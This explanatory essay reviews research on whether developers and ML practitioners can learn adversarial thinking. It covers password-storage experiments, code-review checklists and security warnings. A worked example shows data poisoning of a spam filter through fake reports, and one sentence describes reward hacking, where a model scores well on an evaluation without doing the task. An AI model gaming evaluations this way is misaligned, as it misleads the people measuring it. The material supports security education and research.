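# Can machine learning researchers be trained to think like attackers about their own systems?

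## What adversarial thinking is and how it could be measured

Adversarial thinking is the practice of asking how someone could make a system do something its builder did not intend. Security professionals also call it the security mindset. The idea developed in computer security, the field that protects software and data from people who want to misuse them, and university instructors in that field have tried to teach it since at least 2008.

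Developers of ordinary software write the rules it follows, whereas developers of a machine learning (ML) system collect examples (the training data) and run a procedure that adjusts a model until its outputs fit them. They then check the model on a test set of examples they held back. An attacker can interfere with the training data, the inputs that the finished model receives, or the test. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks and of defences against them. Most ML practitioners, meaning the people who build, train or evaluate models in research or industry, do not specialise in it. The question is whether they look for attacks without being told to, and whether training, checklists, tools or incentives can get them to start and continue. Most of the evidence comes from software developers, and a smaller part comes from ML practitioners.

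### From "thinking like a hacker" to a usable definition

The best-known description of adversarial thinking comes from *The Security Mindset* by Bruce Schneier (2008), a cryptographer and security writer. He writes that engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make them fail. He recalls opening a toy ant farm with a friend and finding no ants, only a card to fill in with an address where the company would mail them. His friend had not known that ants came by post, but Schneier was interested that the company would send a tube of live ants to any address a customer wrote down.

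Readers commenting on Schneier's essay objected that good engineers study failure all the time. One of them, Pat Cahalan, added a distinction missing from Schneier's contrast. Engineers mostly study failures that nobody intends, such as a flood softening the soil under a building, while security people study failures that an intelligent opponent causes on purpose.

In *Cybersecurity Education in Universities* (2013), Fred Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called adversarial thinking the essence of game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. But the editorial added that game theory starts from a complete list of each player's moves, whereas much of the work in security is finding out which moves exist. The owner of a website, for example, cannot list everything that a stranger might type into it.

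Teachers often describe adversarial thinking as "thinking like a hacker". In *Early Post-Secondary Student Performance of Adversarial Thinking*, Young and Krishnamurthi (2021) identify three problems with this phrase. People who use it seldom define "hacker", and if a hacker is a person who engages in adversarial thinking, the definition is circular. The phrase also treats hackers as a fixed type of person, and Young and Krishnamurthi know of no evidence that they are. Finally, the phrase is hard to turn into anything a researcher can measure.

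The circle matters partly because research on how hackers think appears to be recent. *Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023), a study of people who attack systems professionally, reports no known earlier work that focused on the question. Trinity's *Calling for top cyber talent*, a recruitment notice from Stanford University, offers security experts $2,000 for about ten hours in a study of skills that it describes as tacit and hard to measure.

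In *Teaching Adversarial Thinking for Cybersecurity*, Hamman and Hopkinson (2016) rejected the shorthand because nobody can derive learning outcomes from it. They drew instead on psychologist Robert Sternberg's theory, which divides intelligence into analytical, creative and practical parts, and defined adversarial thinking as the ability to adopt hackers' technical capabilities, unconventional perspectives and strategic reasoning.

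One of their cases shows all of these. In 1988 Clifford Stoll published an account of an intruder who knew Unix as well as a professional administrator. A text editor on the machines had a mail feature that moved files into other users' directories. The intruder saw that it could also move a file into the system's own directory, and used this to gain full control. Then the intruder altered the logs and installed hidden ways back in. The editor's developers had probably never considered mail to the system directory, since nobody had a legitimate reason to send any. Hamman and Hopkinson's definition is a real advance because an examiner could test each part separately, but it is still somewhat circular because it relies on the word "hackers".

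Young and Krishnamurthi prefer the wording of *Cybersecurity Curricula 2017* (Joint Task Force on Cybersecurity Education, 2017), a university curriculum that the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and three other bodies issued. It describes adversarial thinking as thinking that "considers the potential actions of the opposing force working against the desired result". Under this definition, anyone can think adversarially at one moment and stop at the next. CS2023, the ACM's computer science curriculum, keeps adversarial thinking as one of seven concepts that run through all of security.

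Young and Krishnamurthi would still change two words. "Opposing" is too strong, because a bad outcome need not be the reverse of what anyone wanted, and "desired" doesn't specify whose desires count. They would rather refer to the results that the system's builder intended. The definition would then also cover cases without a criminal, such as reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score on an evaluation without doing the task it is meant to measure. The model need not oppose anyone, but the people who wrote the evaluation could still have asked beforehand how this might happen.

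In AI safety the term has a more demanding sense, which goes back to *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky argued that a builder can go on finding and patching flaws forever. As LessWrong's *Security Mindset* summarises the argument, a secure system needs a positive case for its security that rests on few assumptions, all very certain, and guarantees something worth having. Noticing a flaw is much easier than making that case, but a builder who never notices any will not be able to make it.

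### What people with the mindset report

*The security mindset* (Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 21 cybersecurity professionals who strongly identified with a minimal description of the mindset. From these interviews, the researchers identified three connected activities. Monitoring means watching for anomalies, things that look slightly off. Investigating means finding out whether a security flaw lies behind an anomaly. Evaluating means judging how much the flaw matters in its wider setting. In the ant-farm story, noticing that the card takes any address is monitoring, finding out whether the company checks the address is investigating, and deciding that unwanted ants are only a nuisance is evaluating.

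According to Schoenmakers and colleagues, the three activities develop in different ways. This makes it harder to test for a single trait, but teachers may be able to train one activity without waiting for the others. The interviewees mostly valued the mindset, but they also described mental health pressures, tension at work and damage to personal relationships, so an employer who wants every engineer to think this way all day is asking for something that can harm them.

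All 21 interviewees already believed they had the mindset, and their own accounts cannot show that they find more flaws than their colleagues do. The interviews are better evidence of what the activity involves than of who is good at it.

In a comment on Schneier's essay, the programmer Emmett Shear reported being unable to build a product and secure it on the same day, though the job included both.

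### One spam filter, seen from two sides

The two ways of looking can differ greatly. Suppose a company runs email for small businesses. Its filter scores each incoming message and sends it to the junk folder if the score passes a cut-off. Because spam keeps changing, the company retrains the filter every week on reports from users, who press a button marked "spam" or "not spam".

The builder asks how often the filter is right. The builder holds back 5,000 of each week's 50,000 user reports as a test set, and the filter agrees with the users on 98 per cent of them. The builder also watches for drift, the gradual change in incoming mail that makes an older model less accurate, and corrects for it by retraining the filter weekly. Some users press the wrong button, but their mistakes are few and scattered. All of this is competent work. Hamman's textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* observes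 that technicians can manage equipment faults by probabilities, asking how often things fail on average, and the builder treats wrong reports the same way.

An attacker asks who can file a report. Anyone with an account can, and accounts are free. Mail from a tile shop, for example, might draw 12 reports in a normal week, 4 of them "spam" and 8 "not spam". If the filter scored senders only by their share of spam reports, the shop's score would be 4/12, or 33 per cent, well below a cut-off of 80 per cent. A rival opens 60 accounts, signs them up for the shop's newsletter and reports it as spam from each. The share is now 64/72, or 89 per cent, and the shop's invoices start going to junk. The 60 false reports make up about 0.12 per cent of the week's total, so the accuracy figure hardly moves. The builder's test may not even count the blocked mail as an error, because the test set comes from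 the same reports, most of which now label the shop's mail as spam. Tampering with training data in this way is called data poisoning.

A spammer with the opposite aim can change only the message, leaving the training data and the filter as they are. The spammer opens an account, sends it a draft, checks whether the draft lands in junk, and rewords it until a version gets through. Young and Krishnamurthi gave an introductory class a similar task in its first week. The students pasted a passage into an online plagiarism detector, then changed the wording to avoid detection while keeping the meaning.

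Security people write such possibilities down in a threat model, which states who might attack a system, what they want and what they can do. The tile shop's threat model might describe a rival business that wants the shop's mail blocked. The rival can open free accounts and file reports, but cannot see the filter's code or change other people's reports. Because the rival can open new accounts, the company could ignore reports from accounts less than a month old, but a rival who learns of this rule will open the accounts a month early. Researchers call an attack adaptive when the attacker designs it with full knowledge of the defence. Attacks by people who don't know the defence are an easier test. The company could find the weakness in its rule sooner through red teaming, in which people or programs test a system by trying to make it fail.

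### Why a competent builder misses the attack

The builder's oversight has at least three possible explanations, which call for different remedies. They are adapted from *The Case for Adaptive Security Interventions* (2020), which used psychology to explain why developers who want secure code fail to write it, focusing on knowledge, attention and intention.

A builder who misses an attack might have seen it at once if someone had asked. The same review cites a study by Oliveira and colleagues in which 53 per cent of participants could not connect flaws they knew about with the task in front of them. Psychologists call it goal neglect when someone disregards a requirement they have understood and still remember. Users of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf) behave similarly. *Are You Sure?* (2026) found that people absorbed in their main task had no attention left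 for security, and that those who resisted attacks differed from the rest more in habitual scepticism than in technical knowledge. The finding may not apply to builders, who know far more about their systems and do different work.

A builder may also look hard and find nothing, because spotting an attack takes skill. The builder has to know that one person can run sixty accounts and that the labels in a test set can be deliberately false. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), a study of how developers review code, stressed concrete attack scenarios and practical knowledge, along with mindset and prompting.

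People may also not know that they lack the skill. *The Soft Skills of Software Learning Development* (2022) reports early results from 70 students and 73 developers. They estimated what share of other people's web applications had five common flaws, and later what share of their own did. Both groups appeared to think they were better than average at preventing these flaws.

The builder may instead know about false reports but be too busy with a launch to guard against them. *DASP* (2022), a study of why developers take up security practices, found that they see the drawbacks, such as lost time and late features, sooner than the benefits, and that they usually ignore security or hand it over when the team has a specialist. Tools also matter, because if the retraining software accepts every report by default, most companies that use it will too. A secure default, meaning a setting that is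 safe unless the user changes it, would protect the same companies with no extra effort.

Each explanation predicts a different pattern of results.

| Main cause | Training | Checklists | Tools | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Helps while the course is fresh, then fades unless a habit forms | Even a one-line reminder helps a lot, for as long as people see it | Warnings help if they arrive during the task | Pay helps by keeping the subject in view |
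| Skill | Produces large gains that remain after the reminders stop | Help where an item names the flaw and says how to test for it | Programs that find the flaw themselves help; open questions do not | Little effect in the short run, since effort cannot replace knowledge |
| Tools and rewards | Raises test scores and leaves products as they were | People tick the boxes and carry on | Secure defaults improve products without changing anyone's thinking | Large effect, which ends when the reward does |

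All three can be true of the same person, and most programmes mix the remedies, since a course also reminds people about security and often signals what their boss wants. Researchers can separate attention from skill with a security request, which is an explicit instruction to attend to security in a task. Suppose 70 of 100 developers find a flaw when told to look for it, but only 20 of a similar 100 find it when nobody mentions security. Then about 30 in each hundred lack the skill or the time, and another 50 could have found the flaw but did not look.

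Secure defaults make it harder to tell from a finished product whether its developers thought like attackers. Changing a default can make thousands of programs safer without any of their developers thinking about attackers. That is valuable, and for some purposes it may be a better investment than training, but it does not show that anyone has learned to think differently.

### Four steps from concern to habit

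Studies of adversarial thinking measure very different things, so it helps to place each result on a four-step scale, from easiest to hardest.

The lowest level is stated concern, where a person says that attacks matter. Surveys, interviews and studies of what people write measure this. *Understanding phishing discussions on stack overflow and information security stack exchange* concluded from posts on two question-and-answer sites that developers already have the right mindset about threats. But people who post about phishing (fraudulent messages that trick the reader into giving something away) have already chosen to think about it, so their posts are weak evidence about developers who never raise the subject.

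The next step is prompted detection, which means finding a flaw after being told to look for one. Young and Krishnamurthi's plagiarism exercise tested this. Their students were good at adopting an attacker's viewpoint, but the assignment had asked them to trick the detector. The builder of the spam filter would face the same kind of test if a colleague asked, "How could someone abuse the report button?"

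Unprompted detection is finding the flaw when the task did not mention security or attack. To test for it, a researcher could give a builder the filter, ask for better accuracy and see whether the builder brings up the report button. This is hard to do well, because an invitation from a security laboratory or a consent form that names the topic reveals what is being tested. Asking afterwards whether the builder had considered attacks is also a prompt. The researcher should count false alarms as well. If 2 of a system's 20 parts have flaws, a reviewer who objects to all 20 finds both but does not separate them from the 18 sound parts. The measurement should therefore include the evaluating that Schoenmakers and colleagues describe.

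The highest level is unprompted detection that lasts and transfers to a different kind of system from the one used in training. For example, six months after a course that used spam filters, a former student builds a restaurant ranking from customers' clicks and asks, unprompted, who can click and how often. *Security Mindset Fundamentals and Second Language Learning* (Kuiken, 2023) defines the security mindset as an ingrained habit, and only a test of this kind can distinguish a habit from a good performance on a single day. It also takes the most work to run, because researchers have to find the same people again months later and give them a new task.

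### Can most developers follow the advice?

Adam Shostack, who worked on threat modelling at Microsoft and wrote the textbook *Threat Modeling* (2014), argues that most developers cannot follow the advice to "think like an attacker". He compares it to telling a person who enjoys cooking to think like a professional chef. The home cook has never planned a menu for a full restaurant, and being willing to try doesn't teach them how. A developer who tries anyway is likely to make up an attacker and defend against that one.

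Shostack would rather have developers ask structured questions about the system itself: what they are building, what can go wrong and what they will do about it. Microsoft's standard list of threats includes tampering. A developer who asks who could tamper with the spam filter's training data will think of the report button without having to imagine a criminal.

The usual reply is that parts of the skill may be teachable. According to Kuiken, Hamman and Hopkinson held that instruction could improve students' strategic reasoning, but wondered whether teachers could develop creative thinking or only identify the students who had it. With three colleagues, they later proposed lessons in basic game theory in *Teaching Game Theory to Improve Adversarial Thinking in Cybersecurity Students* (2017). Schneier also thought the mindset was far harder to teach than cryptography or safecracking, though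 in the same essay he praised a University of Washington course that was trying to teach it.

Research on personnel selection does not settle how much of adversarial thinking is innate. *Validation of Cyber Test for Future Soldiers* describes a study of 139 people in cybersecurity work, in which the ability to detect errors correlated weakly (0.23) with superiors' ratings and technical knowledge did not correlate significantly with them. It also describes a study in which cybersecurity personnel were more suspicious than other military staff, and more so the longer they had served. This may be because the work teaches suspicion or because trusting people leave.

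Technical knowledge and strategic reasoning look like the most teachable parts of adversarial thinking, but they help mainly once a person has started looking for an attack. The doubts are about whether people can be taught to start looking, as someone does when they read the ant-farm card and find it odd. Shostack's questions avoid this problem by prompting people to look. So does simply asking developers for security, which experiments have found changes what they do.

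## Experiments with security requests, pay and checklists

If developers overlook attacks mainly because nothing has drawn their attention to security, a one-sentence request for it should change the code they write. Alena Naiakshina and other researchers, most of them at the University of Bonn, have tested this repeatedly with the same small programming task, storing the passwords of people who register on a website. The task works well because security experts agree on the threat and the remedy, so a researcher can tell from the finished code whether the developer dealt with the threat.

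The threat is that someone steals the site's database. If it holds the passwords as plain text, the thief can log in as any user, often on other sites too, since people reuse passwords. A careful developer stores only a hash of each password, a string that is easy to compute from the password but impractical to turn back into it. When a user logs in, the site hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash.

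The thief can still guess passwords, hash each guess and look for matches. To make this harder, a good program adds a salt (a random string, different for each user) before hashing, so that the thief cannot look up the results in a ready-made table. It also uses a deliberately slow hash function. If a fast function takes a millionth of a second per guess and a slow one takes a tenth of a second, a million guesses take one second with the fast function and about 28 hours with the slow one. Bcrypt and PBKDF2 are slow, while MD5, an old function that many developers still know, is fast and has known weaknesses.

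### Forty students

Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues studied 20 computer science students in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017) and extended the sample to 40 in *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (2018). Each student was paid 100 euros and had up to eight hours in a laboratory to finish the registration page of a university social network. The recruitment notice described a study of how usable some programming libraries were. Half the students received written instructions to store the passwords securely, and the other half received the same task with no mention of security.

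Of the 20 students who were asked to store the passwords securely, 12 did so, compared with none of the 20 who were not asked. Any hash function counted as secure, which is a lenient standard. The laboratory computers also kept each version of the code that the students compiled, so the researchers could see who had tried and given up. Of the students who were asked, 14 had tried, compared with 2 of those who were not. Since 12 of the 14 succeeded, the request seems to have worked mainly by getting people to try.

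Half of each group used Spring, a programming framework with a built-in function for storing passwords safely. The rest used JavaServer Faces, which required them to put the parts together themselves. Among students who received the request, 7 of 10 succeeded with Spring and 5 of 10 with JavaServer Faces, and the Spring solutions were generally better. Without the request, Spring made no difference, because its function is not on by default and none of the ten students who had it switched it on.

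The successful students had all copied their security code from the web, so they mostly needed to know what to search for. Naiakshina and colleagues also asked how many security courses each student had taken, from none to four, and found no detectable link with secure storage. The odds ratio was 1.39, with an interval from 0.29 to 7.02. That range is compatible with courses doing harm or a great deal of good, so the estimate is too imprecise to count against them.

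Afterwards, the 20 students who had not been asked for security described their thinking. Eight had not known that hashing and salting mattered. Three had focused on getting the page to work, two said security was not part of the task, and three had known it was needed but gave no reason for leaving it out. Two had tried and failed, and two wrongly believed that their passwords were safe.

### Freelancers who thought the job was real

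Of the 28 students who did not store passwords securely, 15 said they would have done so for a real employer. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) tested this by hiring freelancers in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*. In a first trial, they advertised the university task as a paid job, but the freelancer who took it assumed that a student was paying for help with homework. They then invented a start-up for sharing sports photographs, built a website for it and told freelancers that it had just lost its developer. They sent the offer to 260 Java programmers and randomly assigned each a version with or without a security request and a fee of 100 or 200 euros.

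Forty-three freelancers submitted usable work, but the researchers excluded one from the statistics because he had suspected he was in a study. Of the remaining 42, half had been asked to store passwords securely. In their first submissions, 13 of the 21 who were asked did so, against 4 of the 21 who were not, so success was about three times as common with the request. The researchers estimated that the odds of success (successes divided by failures) were 6.55 times higher with the request, with a confidence interval of 1.44 to 37.04. The request probably had an effect, but its size is very uncertain.

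The publisher has attached a corrigendum notice to this paper. The individual submissions listed in the 2019 version do at least add up to the published totals, and they also show what the request changed.

| First submission | No request (21) | Security request (21) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 14 | 3 |
| Reversible encoding or encryption | 3 | 5 |
| Fast hash, such as MD5 | 2 | 7 |
| Slow hash (bcrypt or PBKDF2) | 2 | 6 |

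Of the 21 freelancers who got the request, 18 tried to protect the passwords, compared with 7 of the 21 who didn't get it. But only 6 of the 18 chose a slow hash. Five used MD5, and three used Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse. One freelancer who chose Base64 thought the result would be very hard to decrypt. Others encrypted the passwords with a key they had made from the website's name.

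When a freelancer stored passwords as plain text, the researchers also replied that they had noticed this and asked for secure storage. Eighteen people received this reply, including the one who suspected a study. Twelve of them then hashed the passwords, but only four used a slow hash function. The 18 took a median of about three hours to respond, though one called the job "a piece of cake" and added unsalted MD5 in ten minutes.

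At the 100-euro fee, 11 of 31 programmers accepted the offer that mentioned security, compared with 12 of 18 for the offer that did not. People who doubted their security skills may have declined the first offer, which would make the security request look more effective than it was. The student experiment did not have this problem, because students signed up before they saw either version of the task, and the request had at least as large an effect there.

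### Pay

Of the 20 freelancers paid 100 euros, 6 stored passwords securely in their first submission, compared with 11 of the 22 paid 200 euros. The difference is not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out an effect of pay. If the true rates were 30 and 50 per cent, researchers would need roughly 90 freelancers at each fee to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Naiakshina and colleagues said that they could find only large effects.

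Pay did affect whether programmers took the work. When the offer asked for security, 14 of 20 accepted it at 200 euros and 11 of 31 at 100, a significant difference. Freelancers seem to have priced security as an extra. When the researchers asked one freelancer for secure storage after a plain-text submission, the freelancer wanted another 20 euros.

Both fees were flat, however, so a freelancer earned the same with MD5 as with bcrypt, or with no security at all until someone complained. The experiment therefore tested whether better-paid people are more careful, but not whether people look harder for attacks when they earn money by finding them. To test that, an employer would have to tie a bonus to the security of the code.

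### Other developers, and AI assistants

Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2020), in *Replication*, hired freelancers for the same task but told them that it was research. The earlier freelancer result held, so the deception had made no large difference. At least among freelancers, this gives little support to the students' claim that they would behave better in real work.

*Don't Blame Developers!*, a doctoral thesis by Naiakshina (2020), describes a later study with 36 developers employed by software companies, recruited through their employers and a German business network. They handed in significantly more secure solutions than the students did, and made better technical choices than either the students or the freelancers. Asking for security still improved their work significantly, and so did the more helpful framework. The company developers knew they were taking part in research,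 and they may differ from freelancers in training, working habits or how their employers recruit, so we can't tell from the study why they did better.

All of these studies came before developers routinely used AI assistants to write code. *The AI tool can't make it any worse* (Yardim, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) repeated the task with 21 students in 2023 and 80 freelancers in 2024. The freelancers were split into four groups of 20. One group was told to use an AI tool, one to store the passwords securely, and one to do both, while the fourth received no extra instruction. At first submission, 30 of the 40 freelancers who were asked for secure storage had hashed the passwords, compared with 6 of the 40 who were not. The gap is as wide as it was in 2018, in a sample twice as large.

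The solutions had also improved. Of the 30 who hashed after a request, 22 used a deliberately slow method, compared with 6 of 13 in 2019. AI assistants may be part of the reason, but the researchers also recruited from a different website, and five years had passed.

Using an AI assistant did not make up for the lack of a security request. Of the 20 freelancers whose only extra instruction was to use an AI assistant, 15 used one, and only 2 of the 20 hashed the passwords. One of the students asked ChatGPT about checking passwords, and the answer mentioned bcrypt among suggestions for making the page work. The student adopted all the suggestions except bcrypt.

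Among freelancers told both to use an AI assistant and to secure the passwords, all 13 who used an assistant hashed the passwords, compared with 1 of the 7 who did not. Yardim and colleagues attribute this to AI help combined with clear guidance. They may be right, but the freelancers chose whether to follow the instruction to use AI, and someone who ignores that instruction may well ignore the one about security too. Assistants have also improved greatly since 2024, and one that hashed passwords without being asked would make secure storage the default.

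Yardim and colleagues paid every freelancer the same because pay had made no difference in a 2019 experiment. That experiment was too small to show that pay doesn't matter, and the effect of pay is still unknown.

### Reviewing someone else's code

A developer who neglects security while writing a program may have run out of time. Code review, in which a second developer reads each change before it becomes part of the product, is standard in most companies. Reviewers are already looking for faults and can report one in a single comment. In *Code Reviewing as Methodology for Online Security Studies with Developers*, Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues asked freelancers to review code that stored passwords badly. *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers* (Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith, 2022), a summary of the whole series, reports that 44 freelancers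 took part and that the results on awareness and requests resembled those from the programming tasks.

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger review experiment with 150 participants, about 70 per cent of whom had at least three years of professional experience. Each participant reviewed 160 lines of Java that registered users for a web service. The researchers had planted two flaws in the code. When the database reported an error, the program wrote the user's details to a log file, where anyone with access could read them. The program also hashed passwords with MD5.

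The researchers assigned reviewers at random to four conditions. One group received no special instructions. A second learned that the researchers were interested in security problems and read a definition of a vulnerability. The other two groups received the same instructions and a checklist, either a general one with 22 questions or a tailored one with 7, all of which applied to this code. Both lists included questions that pointed towards the planted flaws.

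| Condition | Reviewers | Found the log flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Security request | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Request and general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Request and tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The paper prints 61 per cent for the last figure, but 28 of 41 is 68 per cent. The abstract contains a more important error. It states that the request made detection eight times as probable, but eight is the ratio of the odds. Of the 117 reviewers in the three groups with a request, 84 found at least one flaw (72 per cent, or odds of 84 to 33). Of the 33 without one, 8 did (24 per cent, or odds of 8 to 25). Detection was therefore about three times as likely with a request, which is still a large effect for one short instruction.

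Of the 522 people who opened the experiment, only 165 finished, and Braz and colleagues removed 15 of those, for example because they had left no comments. If reviewers who felt lost in a security task were more likely to quit, the figures for the three groups with a request are somewhat too high. The outcome also covered only the two planted flaws, so it left out false alarms.

In an earlier experiment by Braz with other colleagues, *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, developers first reviewed code with no hint. The researchers then told them that the code contained a vulnerability, and a significant share of those who had missed it now found it. This design is weaker than random assignment because everyone had a second look as well as a warning, but the result supports the same conclusion.

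### Why the checklists added so little

Neither checklist improved detection significantly over the security request alone. The tailored list was close to ideal because someone who knew the flaws had shortened it to fit the code, and no real team could count on that. Reviewers had to answer each question, and the software warned them about any they had left unanswered.

The experiment cannot rule out a moderate benefit from the checklist. For the MD5 flaw, the published estimate puts the odds with the tailored list at about 1.3 times those with the request alone, with a 95 per cent interval from roughly 0.4 to 4.1. These data are consistent with a checklist that doubled the odds or one that halved them. The results do make it unlikely that a checklist adds nearly as much as the request did.

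The reviewers' comments suggest why. Of the 76 who had a checklist, 32 found it helpful, often because it sent them back to a line they had passed over. Others had spotted the flaws before they opened the list, and a few ignored it or read it only at the end. Among those who missed the MD5 flaw despite having a checklist, the most common reason was lack of knowledge. One had considered MD5 during the review and judged it a good choice, so the checklist's question about the hash function did not help.

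Findings on ordinary defects are also mixed. Braz and colleagues cite two studies of software requirements inspection that found no significant difference between reading with and without a checklist. They also cite a study in which undergraduates found more problems and raised half as many false alarms with a checklist.

A study by Smarjov, which the same paper cites, was more favourable to security checklists. It examined the checklist that Braz and colleagues adapted for theirs, which is published by OWASP, a foundation that issues free guidance on web security. Smarjov compared use of the OWASP checklist with reports on HackerOne, a platform through which outsiders tell companies about flaws in their products. Outsiders were 2.92 times as likely to find a new vulnerability when developers had not followed the checklist while writing the software.

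This was an observational study of existing teams, without random assignment of checklists. Teams that fill in a long security list probably differ from other teams in other ways too. They may have more time, a security specialist or a manager who cares about security, any of which would reduce the number of flaws even without the list.

The two results are compatible even if taken at face value. Braz and colleagues compared a checklist with a request, whereas Smarjov compared a checklist with whatever the other teams did, which in many cases may have been nothing. In the Braz study, reviewers with a checklist also did far better than those with no instructions. If nobody at a company mentions security, handing out a checklist draws attention to it. The checklists that researchers have written for people who design AI benchmarks may do the same.

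### Was attention the bottleneck?

Braz and colleagues conclude that developers' "mental attitude" plays a role in whether they detect vulnerabilities. The results support this, but they also leave a large role for skill. Comparing developers who received a security request with those who didn't gives a rough estimate of each. Across the student study, the two freelancer studies and the two flaws in the review experiment, the request raised the success rate by 40 to 60 percentage points, but 25 to 54 percent of the developers who received it still failed.

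The division also depends on what counts as secure. In the 2019 freelancer study, 62 per cent hashed the passwords after a request, so most could apparently do it when asked. If only a slow hash counts, the figure drops to 29 per cent, and lack of skill becomes the larger problem. The researchers deliberately checked only that the passwords looked scrambled before accepting work. A manager who does the same after asking for security will overestimate what the request achieved.

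It is also uncertain whether the request works by drawing attention to security, because it tells developers what the client wants and is willing to wait for. The title of the 2019 paper quotes a freelancer who offered to protect the passwords if the client wished, and about ten of the 43 said that security belongs in the client's task description. One asked whether to store the passwords securely, then submitted code that stored them in plain text before the researchers could reply. These people had noticed the issue and left it to someone else, which is closer to a problem of responsibility or incentives than of attention.

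The review experiment is better evidence that attention matters, because a reviewer has little to lose by adding a comment. Reviewers without instructions most often said they missed the log flaw because they were concentrating on other things, such as the structure of the code. For the MD5 flaw, they most often mentioned lack of knowledge. Three people said that finding such a flaw was not their responsibility. The main obstacle therefore seems to vary from flaw to flaw, even among the same set of reviewers.

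The wording of a request matters too. A developer asked to "store the passwords securely" knows what to protect and has nearly been told the remedy, which they can look up and copy. Less direct instructions may help less. *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) reports an experiment in which some developers had to write a specification for a password-storage task. Their solutions were only slightly more secure than the others', and 38 per cent of all participants hashed the passwords and 14 per cent salted them.

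Nobody in the password studies had to discover an attack. The builder of the spam filter described earlier would have to work out that strangers can misuse the report button before having anything to look up. The experiment by Braz and colleagues came closer to this, since the request did not say what was wrong or where, but MD5 is a well-known weakness. These experiments show that a request gets developers to apply familiar defences, but they give little evidence about whether a request helps people find attacks that nobody has described to them.

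All of the gains are in detecting problems when prompted, and what developers say they would do unprompted is a poor guide to what they actually do. In the 2019 study, 30 freelancers said they store passwords securely even when nobody tells them to, but 14 of them had first handed in insecure work. In the 2024 study, 31 of the 40 freelancers who were asked for security said they would have protected the passwords without being asked, but 6 of the 40 comparable freelancers who received no request protected them.

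The researchers did not test whether the effect of a request lasts. Most of the students said after the 2018 experiment that they had learned a lot and would think of security in future jobs, but nobody gave them another task months later. The only reviewer who found the log flaw without instructions worked at a bank that emails staff warnings about sensitive details, such as card numbers, ending up in logs. Those emails were in effect a security request that the employer kept repeating.

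## Experiments with tools that warn, suggest or question

Few employers will remind their developers about security every week, but a tool can do so each time it matters. The tool may make the product safer while developers are using it. It may also make them better at spotting security problems, even after the tool is switched off. Most experiments have measured only the product's safety, which does not show whether developers became more skilled, because people can accept a correction without understanding it.

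### Warnings at the moment of the mistake

PyCrypto is a library, or collection of ready-made code, that many Python programmers have used for encryption. It offers both outdated and sound methods, and a program runs equally well with either. In *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too* (2018), Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues modified the library to warn developers who use a weak method. The warning appears when the developer runs the code, in the same window as the program's output. It names the weak method and the line that uses it, explains what could happen to the data, and supplies safer code to paste in. The developer can follow the advice, ignore it or turn the warning off.

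The researchers recruited most of their participants from GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, and did not mention security in the invitation. The 53 people included in the results had almost 16 years' experience on average. Each had to create and store an encryption key and encrypt a message, using either the ordinary library or the modified one. The instructions, however, said that the app's users might have their devices confiscated and hacked, so both groups had some reason to think about security.

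In the study by Gorski and colleagues, developers who received the advice fixed their insecure code in 8 of 11 task solutions. Gorski and colleagues report this as 73 per cent of participants, but each participant worked on two tasks. Developers using the ordinary library wrote 22 solutions that would have triggered the warning and made only one of them secure. A gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance, even in such a small sample. Five other people saw a warning but left before finishing. Even if all five count as failures, about half of the warnings worked.

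The main weakness was that the researchers had not written a warning for every mistake, so in the group with the modified library, one appeared in only 11 of 22 insecure cases. For example, no warning covered predictable initialisation vectors, which are starting values that should be random so that the same message looks different each time someone encrypts it. Such warnings can catch only mistakes that somebody has already listed. The report button on the spam filter described earlier would not be on any such list, because the danger comes from who can press it, not from a faulty line of code.

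Developers often make the mistake earlier, when they choose an example to copy from the web. In *Stack Overflow Considered Helpful! Deep Learning Security Nudges Towards Stronger Cryptography*, Fischer, Xiao and colleagues (2019) therefore modified Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They trained a neural network on examples from the site to recognise insecure encryption code. When a page contained such code, users saw a warning around it and a list of posts with safer code for the same purpose. If they copied the insecure code anyway, the rest of the page blurred. Economists call such interventions nudges, because they steer a choice without removing any options.

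The researchers tested the nudges on 27 people, mostly students, who had an hour for five small tasks. They randomly assigned 16 people to the modified site and 11 to the ordinary one. When the task was to generate an encryption key, 85 per cent of solutions were secure with nudges and 40 per cent without. When it was to make a program trust only one particular server, the figures were 77 and 33 per cent. There was no clear difference in the other three tasks.

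The paper gives p-values below 0.001 for both gaps, meaning that chance alone would produce gaps this large less than once in a thousand experiments. But with groups this small, those percentages give p-values of about 0.03 and 0.04 at best. The nudges probably helped, since an analysis of all five tasks together also favoured them, but the results for single tasks are less certain than they look.

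The researchers recorded what people copied and found that both groups copied insecure examples in the same proportion, so the warning on the page did not stop the copying. The group with nudges then tended to discard the insecure code instead of pasting it into their programs. Fischer and colleagues attribute this to the blurred page, which appeared just after the user made the mistake. The links to safer posts had less effect, since users clicked on them only 22 times.

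The failures show the limits of relying on a tool. In the secure connection task, every insecure solution from the group with nudges came from code that carried a clear warning. In the initialisation vector task, four insecure solutions used code that the neural network had wrongly marked as safe. Other participants combined pieces of safe examples into insecure code. A developer who had learned to judge the code, rather than only to look for the tool's mark of approval, might have caught these errors.

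### Testing people after the tool is gone

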